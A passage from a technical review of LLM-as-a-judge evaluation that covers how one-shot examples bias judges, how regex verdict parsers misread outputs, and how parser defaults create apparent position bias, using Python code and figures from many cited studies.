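The paper concludes that a judge of this kind can raise a reported accuracy but not lower it. This fits the comparison among the four-example sets but not the comparison with an empty prompt, since the example S4 lowered acceptance on MSVD-QA from 77.7 to 65.0 percent.

### How far the finding reaches

These results all come from one small judge released in 2024, and the large jump comes from one set of examples. Without that set, the results show no sign that more "Yes" examples raise acceptance. The set also had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that acceptance differed by only about 9 points between types of question, too little to explain the jump. But that difference is between the questions the judge had to assess, and examples about the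 order of events could still make a judge more lenient in general.

The verdict came directly from the probabilities of two words, where a bias towards a label should be easiest to see. A judge that writes several sentences of reasoning first may depend less on the example's label, or it may copy the example's reasoning instead. In *CLEV* (2025), a study of judges that mark answers to factual questions, three examples raised macro-F1 by 2 percent, but the judge sometimes applied their reasoning to questions that needed a different approach.

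Ahmad and colleagues did not test pairwise judges, so we do not know whether an example in which B wins similarly biases a judge towards B. If it does, a one-shot prompt cannot balance out the bias, because its single example has only one verdict. A prompt with four examples can include two of each verdict, such as two "Yes" and two "No".

The effect on agreement would then depend on how often people preferred each response in the test. Suppose a judge matches the human label on 70 percent of items, whichever response people preferred. An example that favours B makes the judge more biased, raising this figure to 80 percent when people chose B and lowering it to 50 percent when they chose A. If people chose each response equally often, overall agreement falls to 65 percent. If the researcher always puts the stronger model's response in slot B, and people prefer it 80 percent of the time, overall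 agreement rises to 74 percent.

### Which judges gain from an example

Salinas and colleagues ran the broadest test of a single example, searching through 4,480 judge configurations, half of which included the same solved item. They counted how often each setting appeared among the 100 configurations that agreed best with people. The example helped judges built on large models but hurt those built on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the extra text confuses small models. Their count identifies settings common among the best judges, but it doesn't measure how many points the example added.

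The example was a poor one. It asks for the square root of 81, but its model solution gives 81 instead of 9. The explanation calls both responses correct and prefers B, by 8 points to 2, because it is shorter. A capable judge may learn only the format from this example, while a weaker one may learn something false. The result for small models could therefore reflect the flaws in this example more than the effect of examples in general.

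*Who judges the judges?* (2026) suggests that small models can benefit from examples. In its test, four small models judged whether AI systems complied with rules, with five annotated examples for each criterion. Agreement rose by 11.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B, but fell by 0.2 for Qwen3 1.7B. Qwen3's results changed much more on some individual criteria, including a gain of 43.7 points on one and a loss of 30 on another. With only 44 cases, the paper puts the real uncertainty at about 30 points either way, so these gains are weak evidence against the much larger search by Salinas and colleagues.

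*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* used GPT-5.4, a recent large model, to score the responses in RewardBench 2 and found a small gain from one example. Before each question, the prompt showed one response to a different question and the score GPT-5.4 had given it. The "both" version showed two scored responses.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one call (%) | Accuracy, average of eight calls (%) |
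|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| A good response | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| A bad response | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| Both | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| A good response from another category | 72.4 | 81.7 |

An example from another category worked as well as one from the same category. The example probably helped GPT-5.4 use the scale more steadily, rather than teaching it about the task. That benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged eight calls, which also steadies the scores. A pairwise judge gives no scores, so it may gain even less. The researchers drew a new example for each question, which avoids the risk of one unlucky choice but can't show how much the choice matters.

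More than one example can help some judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, varied the number of random examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. Results usually changed little beyond three to five examples, but two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

Judges also differ in how strongly they respond to other kinds of added text. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 safety judges short explanations of unfamiliar slang and recent events. The explanations helped on average but slightly hurt Qwen3, and the judges that changed their verdicts most on one dataset also tended to do so on another. When the team instead changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on one dataset, although more than 15 percent should have changed under the new definitions. An example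 that illustrates an unusual rubric may therefore have little effect on a judge that learned a different rubric in training.

A shared one-shot prompt can favor some judges over others, as shared wording can. In the MT-Bench test, adding the same three examples to both judges' prompts cut GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 in consistency from 41 percentage points to 14.

### Whether an example makes verdicts readable

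A worked example should help most with coverage, because it shows the judge exactly what to write, but there is little evidence on this. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described above report agreement, accuracy or a related statistic, but not the share of readable verdicts with and without an example. The remaining evidence is the few errors in MT-Bench, which increased for one judge and decreased for another.

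As in PRIMEAPE, strong judges return so few unreadable verdicts that a worked example has almost nothing to fix. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 returned a usable label for all but 43 of 572,688 outputs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that at least 99.99 percent of its judge's replies were valid JSON, over 486,620 calls.

PRIMEAPE's small judges are better suited to this experiment. Someone could run them with the existing prompt and again with one solved item added, then compare coverage between the two runs, as well as agreement on the verdicts that were readable in both.

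### Balancing the example or leaving it out

In a pairwise test, the simplest way to balance an example is to show it twice with the responses swapped. The Canberra item would appear once with the right answer as Response B and once with it as Response A. The labels would then favor neither slot, though the order of the two items may still matter. The swap doesn't balance the content, since the shorter response wins both times. It also leaves ties without an example, which could make a judge even less likely to call them. The prompt becomes longer on every call and is no longer one-shot.

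A researcher who wants to keep a single example can show the original version on a random half of the items and the swapped version on the rest. This takes no extra computation. Any bias towards one slot roughly cancels over the whole test, but it still affects individual verdicts.

Judging each pair in both orders also gives some protection against bias from the example. If the example biases the judge towards B, this favours one response in the first order and the other in the second. Close pairs then get contradictory verdicts, which many teams record as ties, so the bias adds ties rather than wins for one side. The method doubles the number of calls and does not help if the example's verdict is a tie.

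None of these swaps works for a judge that accepts or rejects single answers. Such a judge needs one accepted and one rejected example, and these will differ in content as well as verdict. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels, using at least four different draws of the examples, and reporting the mean and spread alongside a result for the same judge without examples. Four draws require four times as many calls as one, and averaging over them doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as one caused by every example showing an accepted answer.

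They also point to calibration, a method from the 2021 work on GPT-3 that corrects a model's label probabilities for the bias the prompt creates. They did not test it on their judge. It requires those probabilities, so a team that has only the judge's free text cannot use it.

Leaving the example out is the cheapest option, and a good one to consider for strong judges. One sentence about what to look for in each category raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points, more than any of the examples did. The sentence still added 2.1 points when the researchers averaged eight calls, while the examples added almost nothing.

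A prompt without examples can also be biased, and three balanced examples greatly reduced Claude-v1's preference for the first response. A balanced set may be worth using for a weak judge with a strong position bias or many unreadable verdicts. A single example is harder to justify unless the researcher has also tried it with the responses swapped.

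## How a rule-based parser reads a verdict, and how it misreads one

A team's results depend on the parser as well as on the prompt and examples. The parser's rules often fit on a few lines, but small differences in those rules determine which outputs count as A, which count as B and which are excluded.

### A small parser

A typical parser works through five steps:

1. Clean the text, for example by removing the asterisks that mark bold type.
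2. Search for the verdict in the form the prompt requested.
3. If that fails, try looser patterns in a fixed order.
4. If a pattern matches in several places, choose one match, usually the first or the last.
5. Return the label, or "invalid" if no pattern matched.

The patterns are regular expressions, short formulas that describe what a piece of text must look like. Letters in a regular expression stand for themselves, while special signs stand for choices, repetitions or positions. The Python parser below has three patterns for a judge that should end its reply with "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".

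```python
import re

RULES = [
    r"Verdict: *(A|B|tie)\b",          # 1. the requested form
    r"\b(A|B) is (?:\w+ )?better\b",   # 2. a stated preference
    r"\b(A|B|tie)\b",                  # 3. any label standing alone
]

def parse(text):
    text = text.replace("*", "")
    for rule in RULES:
        found = re.findall(rule, text)
        if found:
            return found[-1]           # the last match
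    return "invalid"
```

In rule 1, the space and asterisk allow any number of spaces, and `(A|B|tie)` matches any one of the three labels. `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the first letter of "Answer" doesn't count as a label. Rule 2 accepts both "A is better" and "A is clearly better", because `(?:\w+ )?` allows one extra word. Rule 3 accepts any label that stands alone.

### Eight outputs read by hand

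The next table shows how this parser reads eight invented outputs, first with rule 1 alone and then with all three rules. Most are deliberately awkward, so the error rates are much higher than they would be on a real judge's outputs.

| Judge's output | Human reading | Rule 1 alone | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `B repeats itself. Verdict: **A**` | A | A | A |
| `B is not better than A. It gets the date wrong.` | A | Invalid | B (misread) |
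| `Verdict: A/B/tie` | No verdict | A (misread) | A (misread) |
| `Verdict: A. But wait, A invents a source. Verdict: B` | B | B | B |
| `Both responses deserve the same mark.` | Tie | Invalid | Invalid |
| `The second response wins because it mentions vitamin A.` | B | Invalid | A (misread) |
| `Response A has the right formula, but in the last step it` | No verdict | Invalid | A (misread) |
| `Veredicto: B` | B | Invalid | B |

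Rule 1 alone returns three labels, two of them correct. Adding the looser rules raises the total to seven, but of the four new labels, only the one for the Spanish verdict is correct. Coverage rises from 38 to 88 percent, so anyone who checked only coverage would think the parser had improved greatly.

Rule 2 allows an extra word so that it can accept "clearly", but that word can also be "not", which makes the rule misread the verdict. Rule 3 mistakes the letter in a vitamin's name for a verdict when the judge mentions a vitamin from one of the responses. It also reads a verdict in the reply that broke off before giving one, because the unfinished argument contains the letter A.

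A programmer can fix these errors one at a time, but a fix often causes a new problem. If rule 1 accepted a label only at the end of a line, it would reject the echoed "A/B/tie", as PRIMEAPE's parser does, but it would also reject a clear verdict such as "Verdict: A, because B is too long".

Negation can also cause misreadings. *evaluate chat mmlu*, a script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, extracts answers to multiple-choice questions. It ignores the word "answer" or "choice" if "not" or "n't" follows within about 20 characters and before any answer letter, so it doesn't read "the answer is not B" as B. But the check doesn't cover the word "choose", so "I would not choose B" could still count as B.

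### Failures that a count can and cannot reveal

Reading a sample of the unreadable verdicts usually shows what went wrong. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examined seven judges that scored responses from 1 to 10. Fewer than 3 percent of each judge's outputs were unreadable. For every judge, more than half of these failures were scores written as words or outputs cut off before the score. The parser also reported a failure if it found several numbers and could not determine which was the score, which makes more outputs unreadable but avoids guessing.

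The totals for each label sometimes reveal misread verdicts that a count of parsing failures misses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge a small model's answers to trivia questions. In the first run, the parser returned 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". By these totals, the small model had answered every question correctly at first, but the researchers had already seen wrong answers in the transcripts.

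The parser at first searched for the letters CORRECT anywhere in the output. INCORRECT contains those letters, so the parser recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". Aamir and Bin Adil made the parser match whole words and check for INCORRECT first. They caught the error because a count of zero "incorrect" verdicts was impossible. If the parser had misread only one verdict in twenty, the totals would have looked normal.

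A loose matching rule does not always affect the results much. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) takes the verdict from the probabilities a judge gives to possible next words, and groups the words that mean "no". A loose rule for this group matched 765 entries in one model's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". Replacing it with exact matching changed the study's accuracy measure by at most 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because a judge about to answer yes or no gives "November" almost no probability. A loose rule is more likely to cause errors in text that discusses two responses at length, because the letters A and B appear throughout it.

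### First match, last match or only one

When an output contains two verdicts, the parser must return one or reject both. In the fourth output above, a first-match rule would return A and a last-match rule would return B. A stricter parser would return "invalid" because the labels conflict.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, a study of small open judges, compared the verdict letter at the start of a reply with the reply's final conclusion. The prompt asked for a single character, but the judges could keep writing. In 300 pairs per judge where the reply began with a verdict letter, the two differed in 5.5 percent of readable cases for Qwen3-4B, 5.4 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. A first-match rule would misread all of these cases, so it would affect some judges more than others.

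Taking the last match is usually safer, and *SLMJury* does so on the grounds that a model's final statement gives its settled verdict. This can still misread a judge that gives its verdict first and then comments. Under rule 3 above, "B. The tone of A was too casual" is read as A. PRIMEAPE's parser avoids one form of this problem because a labelled explanation cannot override the verdict before it.

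The parser in *SLMJury* has six levels. It looks for "correct" or "incorrect" first in a special box, then in bold type, after a label such as "verdict:", at the start of the reply, in set phrases such as "the solution is", and finally anywhere in the text. Unlike the first parser of Aamir and Bin Adil, this last search distinguishes the two words, but it would still read "That can't be correct" as "correct".

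The judge's token limit affects which level finds the verdict. With a limit of 10 tokens, the last three levels find most verdicts, while with 8,192 tokens most come from the box. This may do little harm, since a one-word reply is easy to parse. Still, any measured difference between short and long replies is partly due to the parsing rules.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a cautious parser for free text. The parser first looks for a verdict in a named field, and accepts ordinary prose only if exactly one of the possible verdicts appears there. It marks anything else "ambiguous". This rule would reject a response that changes its verdict midway, but it would still read the "A" in "vitamin A" as a verdict if no other label appeared. All 9,060 stored verdicts came from the named field, so the prose rule was unnecessary in practice. The researchers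 kept only hashes of the original outputs, so nobody can parse the text again under a different rule.

### The MMLU-Pro cascade

Some parsers never return "invalid". Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe the one for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options labelled A to J. It extracts answers to exam questions rather than verdicts, but it works in the same way as the small parser above:

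1. Look for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J.
2. Look for "Answer:" followed by a letter.
3. Take the last letter from A to J that stands alone anywhere in the text.
4. Choose an option at random.

The third step can misread ordinary English words as option letters. "I" is a pronoun as well as the ninth option, so the reply "I could not decide" becomes answer I. A sentence that begins with "A" can cause the same error. The fourth step chooses an option at random, so even an empty reply gets a label. A random choice among ten options is correct only about one time in ten, but among two possible verdicts it would be correct half the time. Used on a judge, this step would hide parsing failures by replacing them with random verdicts.

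Nowak and colleagues adapted the cascade for a test in which models repeat the full wording of an option instead of its letter. Their third rule searches for the wording of any option, and their fourth takes the last sentence of the output. A second program then picks the option closest in meaning. The table gives their figures for how often each rule supplied the answer, in percent of outputs, for five of their 13 models.

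| Model | "Answer is" | "Answer:" | Option's wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 17.1 |

Nowak and colleagues describe the last rule as rarely used, which is true of most models, but it supplied about one answer in six for the last model in the table. They trace the problem mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces. All five models have essentially complete coverage, so coverage alone would not show the difference. Anyone who compares judges with a cascade could publish the same breakdown, because the parser already identifies which rule matched.

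### A parser checked against 500 responses

The clearest figures on the trade-off also come from answers rather than verdicts. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on simple tasks such as adding or sorting numbers. It calls a parser sound if every answer it returns is the one the model intended, and complete if it returns an answer whenever the response contains a clear one.

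The researchers' parser tries four rules in order. They checked 500 responses by hand and reported how many each rule handled and how often it extracted a wrong answer.

| Rule | Share of responses (%) | Wrong extractions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a box, as requested | 68.4 | 0.3 |
| Phrase such as "the answer is" | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Output of a block of code | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Number in the last lines | 4.2 | 8.7 |
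| All four in order | 100.0 | 0.9 |

As expected, the error rate rises as the rules become looser. Some of the increase probably comes from the responses themselves, since the last rule receives only those that the others could not handle. The last rule's error rate of 8.7 percent is also the least certain, because it represents roughly two errors in about 21 responses.

Srivastava and colleagues report an overall success rate of 98.7 percent, but this is hard to reproduce from their own table. The success rates of the four rules range from 72.1 to 94.2 percent, and their average, weighted by each rule's share of responses, is 91.6 percent. Later rules may have parsed responses that earlier ones could not, but the paper does not explain the difference. The rate also cannot be a simple count, because 98.7 percent of 500 responses is 493.5. An appendix gives the same rate for 2.1 million outputs,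 far too many to check by hand. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate from a small sample.

### Whose fault is an unreadable answer?

Srivastava and colleagues also examined the 1.3 percent of responses that their parser could not handle. Of these, 47 percent gave contradictory answers, 31 percent buried the answer in very long text, and 22 percent had problems such as endless repetition. They conclude that the models caused these failures, not the parser, and that this supports excluding such responses from the accuracy calculation.

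The evidence for this is weak, because 1.3 percent of 500 is only six or seven responses. The second group is also debatable, because if a person can find the answer in a long text and the parser can't, the parser is at least partly responsible for the failure.

A model that contradicts itself or repeats a character endlessly has failed to answer, which is a reason to count the response as an error. Excluding the response raises the model's score. Exclusion makes more sense when the parser caused the failure, since the model may have answered correctly.

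The parser's validity checks make excluding unparseable answers even riskier. For sorting tasks, an extracted list must contain the original numbers in ascending order, so only a correct answer can pass. The parser would treat a wrongly sorted list as unparseable, and a team that excluded such lists would report 100 percent accuracy on sorting. The checks for division and for the most frequent number have the same effect.

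The published scores suggest that this did not happen. Perfect scores on three of the 14 tasks would give every model an average of at least 21.4 percent, but one compressed version of a small Qwen2.5 model averaged 12.8 percent. The paper's pseudocode also includes every response in the total. So Srivastava and colleagues probably counted at least some unparseable responses as errors, despite their stated decision to exclude them.

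*Inside the Unfair Judge* gives a better argument for exclusion. It compared scores for original and altered responses, excluding outputs without a readable score, and checked that the rate of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between the two groups. Excluding the failures was therefore unlikely to favour either group, whatever caused them. A comparison of judges would need the same check across judges, and PRIMEAPE's coverage figures show that such a comparison can easily fail it.

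Validity checks are also less useful for verdicts than for arithmetic. A program can reject an impossible sum, but A and B are both plausible verdicts on any pair, so the parser has no simple way to detect that it has returned the wrong one.

### Position bias made by the parser

Suppose a judge has no position bias, so it always prefers the same response in a pair, whichever comes first. One output in ten, at random, is unreadable. The table shows the results for 100 pairs, each judged in both orders, if the parser records the unreadable outputs as invalid, as A, or as ties.

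| Unreadable outputs become | Same response twice | A twice | Tie in one order | Tie in both | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | 81 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

When the parser labels unreadable outputs A by default, the judge appears to favour the first response in 10 percent of pairs. This default is correct when the judge meant A but reverses the verdict when the judge meant B. Each pair has exactly one output where the judge meant A and one where it meant B, so the apparent bias equals the share of unreadable outputs.

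*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses the third approach. If the judge's output is invalid, the program queries the judge once more and records a tie if the second output is also invalid, "to avoid introducing systematic bias". A tie favours neither slot, but it makes the judge look undecided and moves the models' win rates towards 50 percent.

A first-match rule can have the same effect as a default. A parser that looks for A in double brackets, then for B, and stops at the first match will return A whenever the judge repeats the list of options before its verdict. A rule that takes the first standalone letter has a similar problem, because judges often discuss Response A before Response B.

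*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a formula that separates a preference for a response from a preference for a slot. In a simplified version, a verdict for slot A counts as +1, one for slot B as −1 and a tie as 0. Let v₁ be the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap:

- Preference for the response that was first in the original order: q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2
- Preference for slot A: b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

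A judge that prefers this response in both orders gives v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, so q is 1 and b is 0. If the second output is unreadable and the parser records A by default, v₂ becomes 1, so q is 0 and b is 1. The judge then appears to prefer a slot rather than a response. If the parser records a tie instead, q and b are both 0.5. With this default, the errors in b cancel out over many pairs if failures are equally common in both orders.

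### Evidence from a forced choice

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* measured a closely related effect. Some software picks whichever of the two verdict letters is more probable at the start of the reply, instead of parsing the text. This always gives a verdict, even if the judge would have begun with something else, such as an explanation.

The study found 924 pairs in which the judge would not have started its reply with a verdict letter in both orders. Under the forced choice, the same slot won both times in 89.7 percent of these pairs, almost always the first slot. When the judges could write a full reply and a parser extracted the verdict, the figure fell to 47.5 percent. These pairs all come from three small Qwen3 models, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

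Accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one percentage point in seven of the study's ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on the pairs where the methods gave different results. A researcher who looked only at agreement with the reference labels could therefore miss a large error in the measured position bias.

A calculation in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) helps interpret the two percentages. Suppose a judge picks its preferred response with probability p in either order. It then contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. If it instead picks the first slot with probability s, regardless of content, it contradicts itself with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is at least 50 percent. Random errors could therefore explain the 47.5 percent, but not the 89.7 percent.

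### What judging in both orders can expose

Judging in both orders can reveal a bias towards one slot, but not whether it comes from the judge or the parser. A team that has saved the outputs can check by parsing them again with "invalid" instead of the default label, or with a last-match rule instead of a first-match one. If the bias shrinks, the parser caused at least part of it. Reading a few dozen outputs in which the same slot won twice would also help.

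Two invalid outputs should not count as a consistent pair. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out in *JudgeSense* that if refusals were treated as another label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score. They exclude refusals but count malformed outputs as disagreements, and never replace them with the nearest label.

Another test is to change the labels or the answer format. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images, and the researchers suspected that their answer format might favour the first one. They replaced a full ranking with a single choice and, separately, replaced the letters with two-character codes. The model still preferred the first image in both tests. With the single choice, it picked the first image 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent expected by chance. An apparent position bias can therefore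 be real rather than the result of a parser error.

Verdicts also change because of ordinary randomness. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. Repeating the same setup changed the outcome for 21.2 percent of prompts, even though the parser extracted a verdict from all but four of the study's 17,000 outputs.

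Some parser errors go unnoticed in the swap test. The vitamin example looks like position bias, because after the swap the judge would write "The first response wins because it mentions vitamin A", and the parser would return A again. But "B is not better than A" becomes "A is not better than B", and rule 2 returns B the first time and A the second. Both labels are wrong, but they refer to the same response, so the judge appears perfectly consistent.

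## Audits that read the same outputs a second time

A researcher can measure a parser's effect on a score by saving the model's outputs and reading them again by another method. The model, the prompt and the text stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the change of method. The second reading takes little time. When Aamir and Bin Adil found that their parser had recorded every "incorrect" as "correct", they regraded their stored transcripts in minutes, without running the small model again.

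Most of the large studies of this kind concern answers to questions, not judges' verdicts. Their findings about unreadable outputs also apply to judges, because extracting a label from free text works much the same way in both cases. Their findings about comparing an extracted answer with the correct one apply less, because a program may have to work out that "2.00" and "2$" are the same answer, while a verdict such as "A" needs no such interpretation.

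### Thirty-six models and one answer line

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 question-answering tasks and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A regular expression extracted the answer, and a program compared it with the correct one. A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, was then given the same responses in full and classified each as correct or incorrect. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's verdicts 97.5 percent of the time.

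Most medium-sized and large models had almost no unreadable answers on multiple-choice questions or questions about a passage, but on mathematics problems the rule failed on more than 60 percent of Llama-3 70B's responses and about 20 percent of Qwen-3 32B's. The table shows how many points of accuracy some models lost because the rule found no answer, and how many they lost because the extracted answer did not match the correct one. The last column gives the average change in rank among the 36 models.

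| Model and task | Lost: no answer found | Lost: no match | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 1B, passages | 18.1 | 5.8 | Down 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, passages | 0.0 | 30.8 | Down 1.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B lost far more points on mathematics than the 8B version did. More than 60 percent of the 70B model's responses were in a form the rule could not read. This lowered its score by 29 points, so at most a little under half of those responses were correct.

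The "no match" losses are often larger, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of them to wordy answers. A judge that writes "Verdict: Response A" could fail similarly if the parser accepts only a single letter. But a parser with three permitted labels would mark this verdict unreadable rather than wrong, which makes the problem easier to notice.

### Where MedVision's rejected responses came from

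MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second reading of model outputs from a medical-image benchmark. Eighteen models measured tumours, lesions, angles and distances, and performed a detection task. The original parser accepted an answer only between two specified tags, so it rejected measurements that models had put in a box or in bold type. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then reread every response and looked for an answer in any form.

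| Task | Responses | Rejected by the rule (%) | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Worst model (% rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0 | 77.0 | 89.7 | Llama-3.2-11B (85) |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2 | 73.8 | 90.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (90.8) |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6 | 93.4 | 98.4 | GLM-4.6V (40.0) |

"Success" here seems to mean that a response contained a readable answer, not that the answer was accurate, because the rates before the second reading are exactly 100 minus the percentage of rejected responses. On tumours, Llama-3.2-11B's rate rose from 14.5 to 97.9 percent after the second reading. Nearly all its responses therefore contained an answer, but the rate does not measure how accurate the measurements were.

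The rejected responses came disproportionately from a few models. If each model answered the same number of questions, as the totals suggest, the worst model accounted for about a fifth of all rejections on each of the first two tasks and a third on detection, compared with an even share of 5.6 percent. A different model was worst on each task, so a team can't identify one model as bad at formatting and assume that the others will format their answers correctly.

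The second reader recovered a little over half of the rejected tumour responses. Most of the others probably contained no answer for any parser to recover, since the second reader failed on only about 0.4 percent of all responses.

### What happens when researchers drop the rest

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested whether 80 models could estimate how likely their answers to exam questions were to be correct. They extracted the models' uncertainty scores with regular expressions and excluded outputs that did not match. This study also concerns answers rather than verdicts, and it did not include a second reading of the excluded outputs.

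Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions, and that many of these responses were wrong. If the excluded outputs were also often wrong, dropping them made small models look better than they were. But for Llama-3 70B on mathematics, many of the unreadable answers may have been correct. A researcher has to read some of the excluded outputs to tell which case applies.

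### Does a better reader make prompts matter less?

An unsuitable scoring method can also make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. If one wording leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write out the text of option B, a strict rule may accept only the first, so the score changes even though the answer is the same.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the models' responses first by a rule and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each response with the correct answer. For each method, they measured how similarly the 12 templates ranked the models, using a correlation that equals 1 when every template gives the same order.

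| Benchmark | Scoring rule | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with Gemini as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Probabilities of the options | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Probabilities of the options | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Probabilities of the options | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and algebra | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three comparisons use only the four open models. In these, the rule compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, while Gemini read an answer the model had written, so they are not second readings of the same text. Only the last two rows compare how a rule and a model read free text. On NarrativeQA, the rule counted shared words, which is a poor way to compare answers phrased differently. On MATH, the rule could recognize equivalent formulas, and it did as well as Gemini.

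So the paper shows that a poor scoring method can exaggerate the effect of prompts, but not that rule-based scoring generally does. A verdict of A, B or tie is easier to extract than a formula, so a carefully written parser should also work well for judges. Some of the effect of prompts is real. When people checked one model's answers under all 12 templates, correctness stayed the same across templates for 86 percent of ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52 percent of GPQA Diamond questions. PRIMEAPE suggests the same about judges, since only part of the change between its prompts followed coverage.

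### Verdict lines read by a rule and by three models

The closest parallel to a judge's verdict comes from computer security. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) asked 68 models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each response had to begin with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". This is the same form as a judge's decision to accept or reject, although the models were assessing code rather than another model's output.

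The code came in pairs, one version with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed by programmers. A model scored a point if it gave the right verdict on both. Cichoń and Dmitruk took the majority verdict from three responses for each version, then had three other models read every response. The choice of reader made almost no difference to the typical model's score, with a median change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.17.

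Unreadable verdicts were again concentrated in a few models. Of the 61 open models the researchers ran themselves, only four gave unreadable verdicts 5 percent of the time or more, and three of those improved noticeably with another reader.

| Model | Unreadable responses (%) | Reason | Score with the rule | Score with another reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R-7B | 27 | Wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Verdict:" | 0.07 | 0.12 |
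| Distilled DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19 | No verdict line | 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 11 | Verdict in bold type | 0.083 | 0.114 |

A rule that ignored the asterisks around bold type parsed all but 0.5 percent of Ministral's verdicts, so a second model was not needed to read them. VulnLLM-R wrote its verdicts in the format from its training, and a rule could have parsed those too if someone had read a few of its outputs first.

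When a response's explanation contradicts its verdict line, it is unclear which should count as the verdict. A gpt-oss-20b model altered to stop refusing requests labelled both versions vulnerable in 99 percent of pairs. The three readers agreed with its verdict line only 63 to 66 percent of the time, because the explanation often pointed to a different conclusion. The model scored 0.006 under the rule, which was applied to the verdict line the prompt had asked for, and 0.16 to 0.18 with the readers, which went by the argument. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend keeping the rule and reporting how often another model disagrees with it.

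The choice of reader also mattered. One of the three, gpt-oss-120b, often read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". This lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064, even though every GPT-5.2 response had a verdict line that a simple rule could read correctly.

### A strong judge with almost no unreadable verdicts

The cybersecurity audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* covers both model answers and judge verdicts. Ten models answered 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 judged all 486,620 answers. It extracted each model's answer, marked it correct or incorrect, and returned the result in JSON. The models' answers were often hard to parse with rules, but the judge's verdicts almost never were.

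The choice of rule for extracting answers had little effect on most models. On one benchmark, scores from three official rules applied to the same text differed by a median of 1.3 points among the eight affected models. But one of the eight, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3 percent when its whole output had to match the correct answer and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match.

On another benchmark, the rule could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the official scoring ignored unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100 percent. With the unreadable answers counted as errors, it scored 0.2 percent. When the researchers standardized the whole procedure and ran the model again, it scored 70.9 percent.

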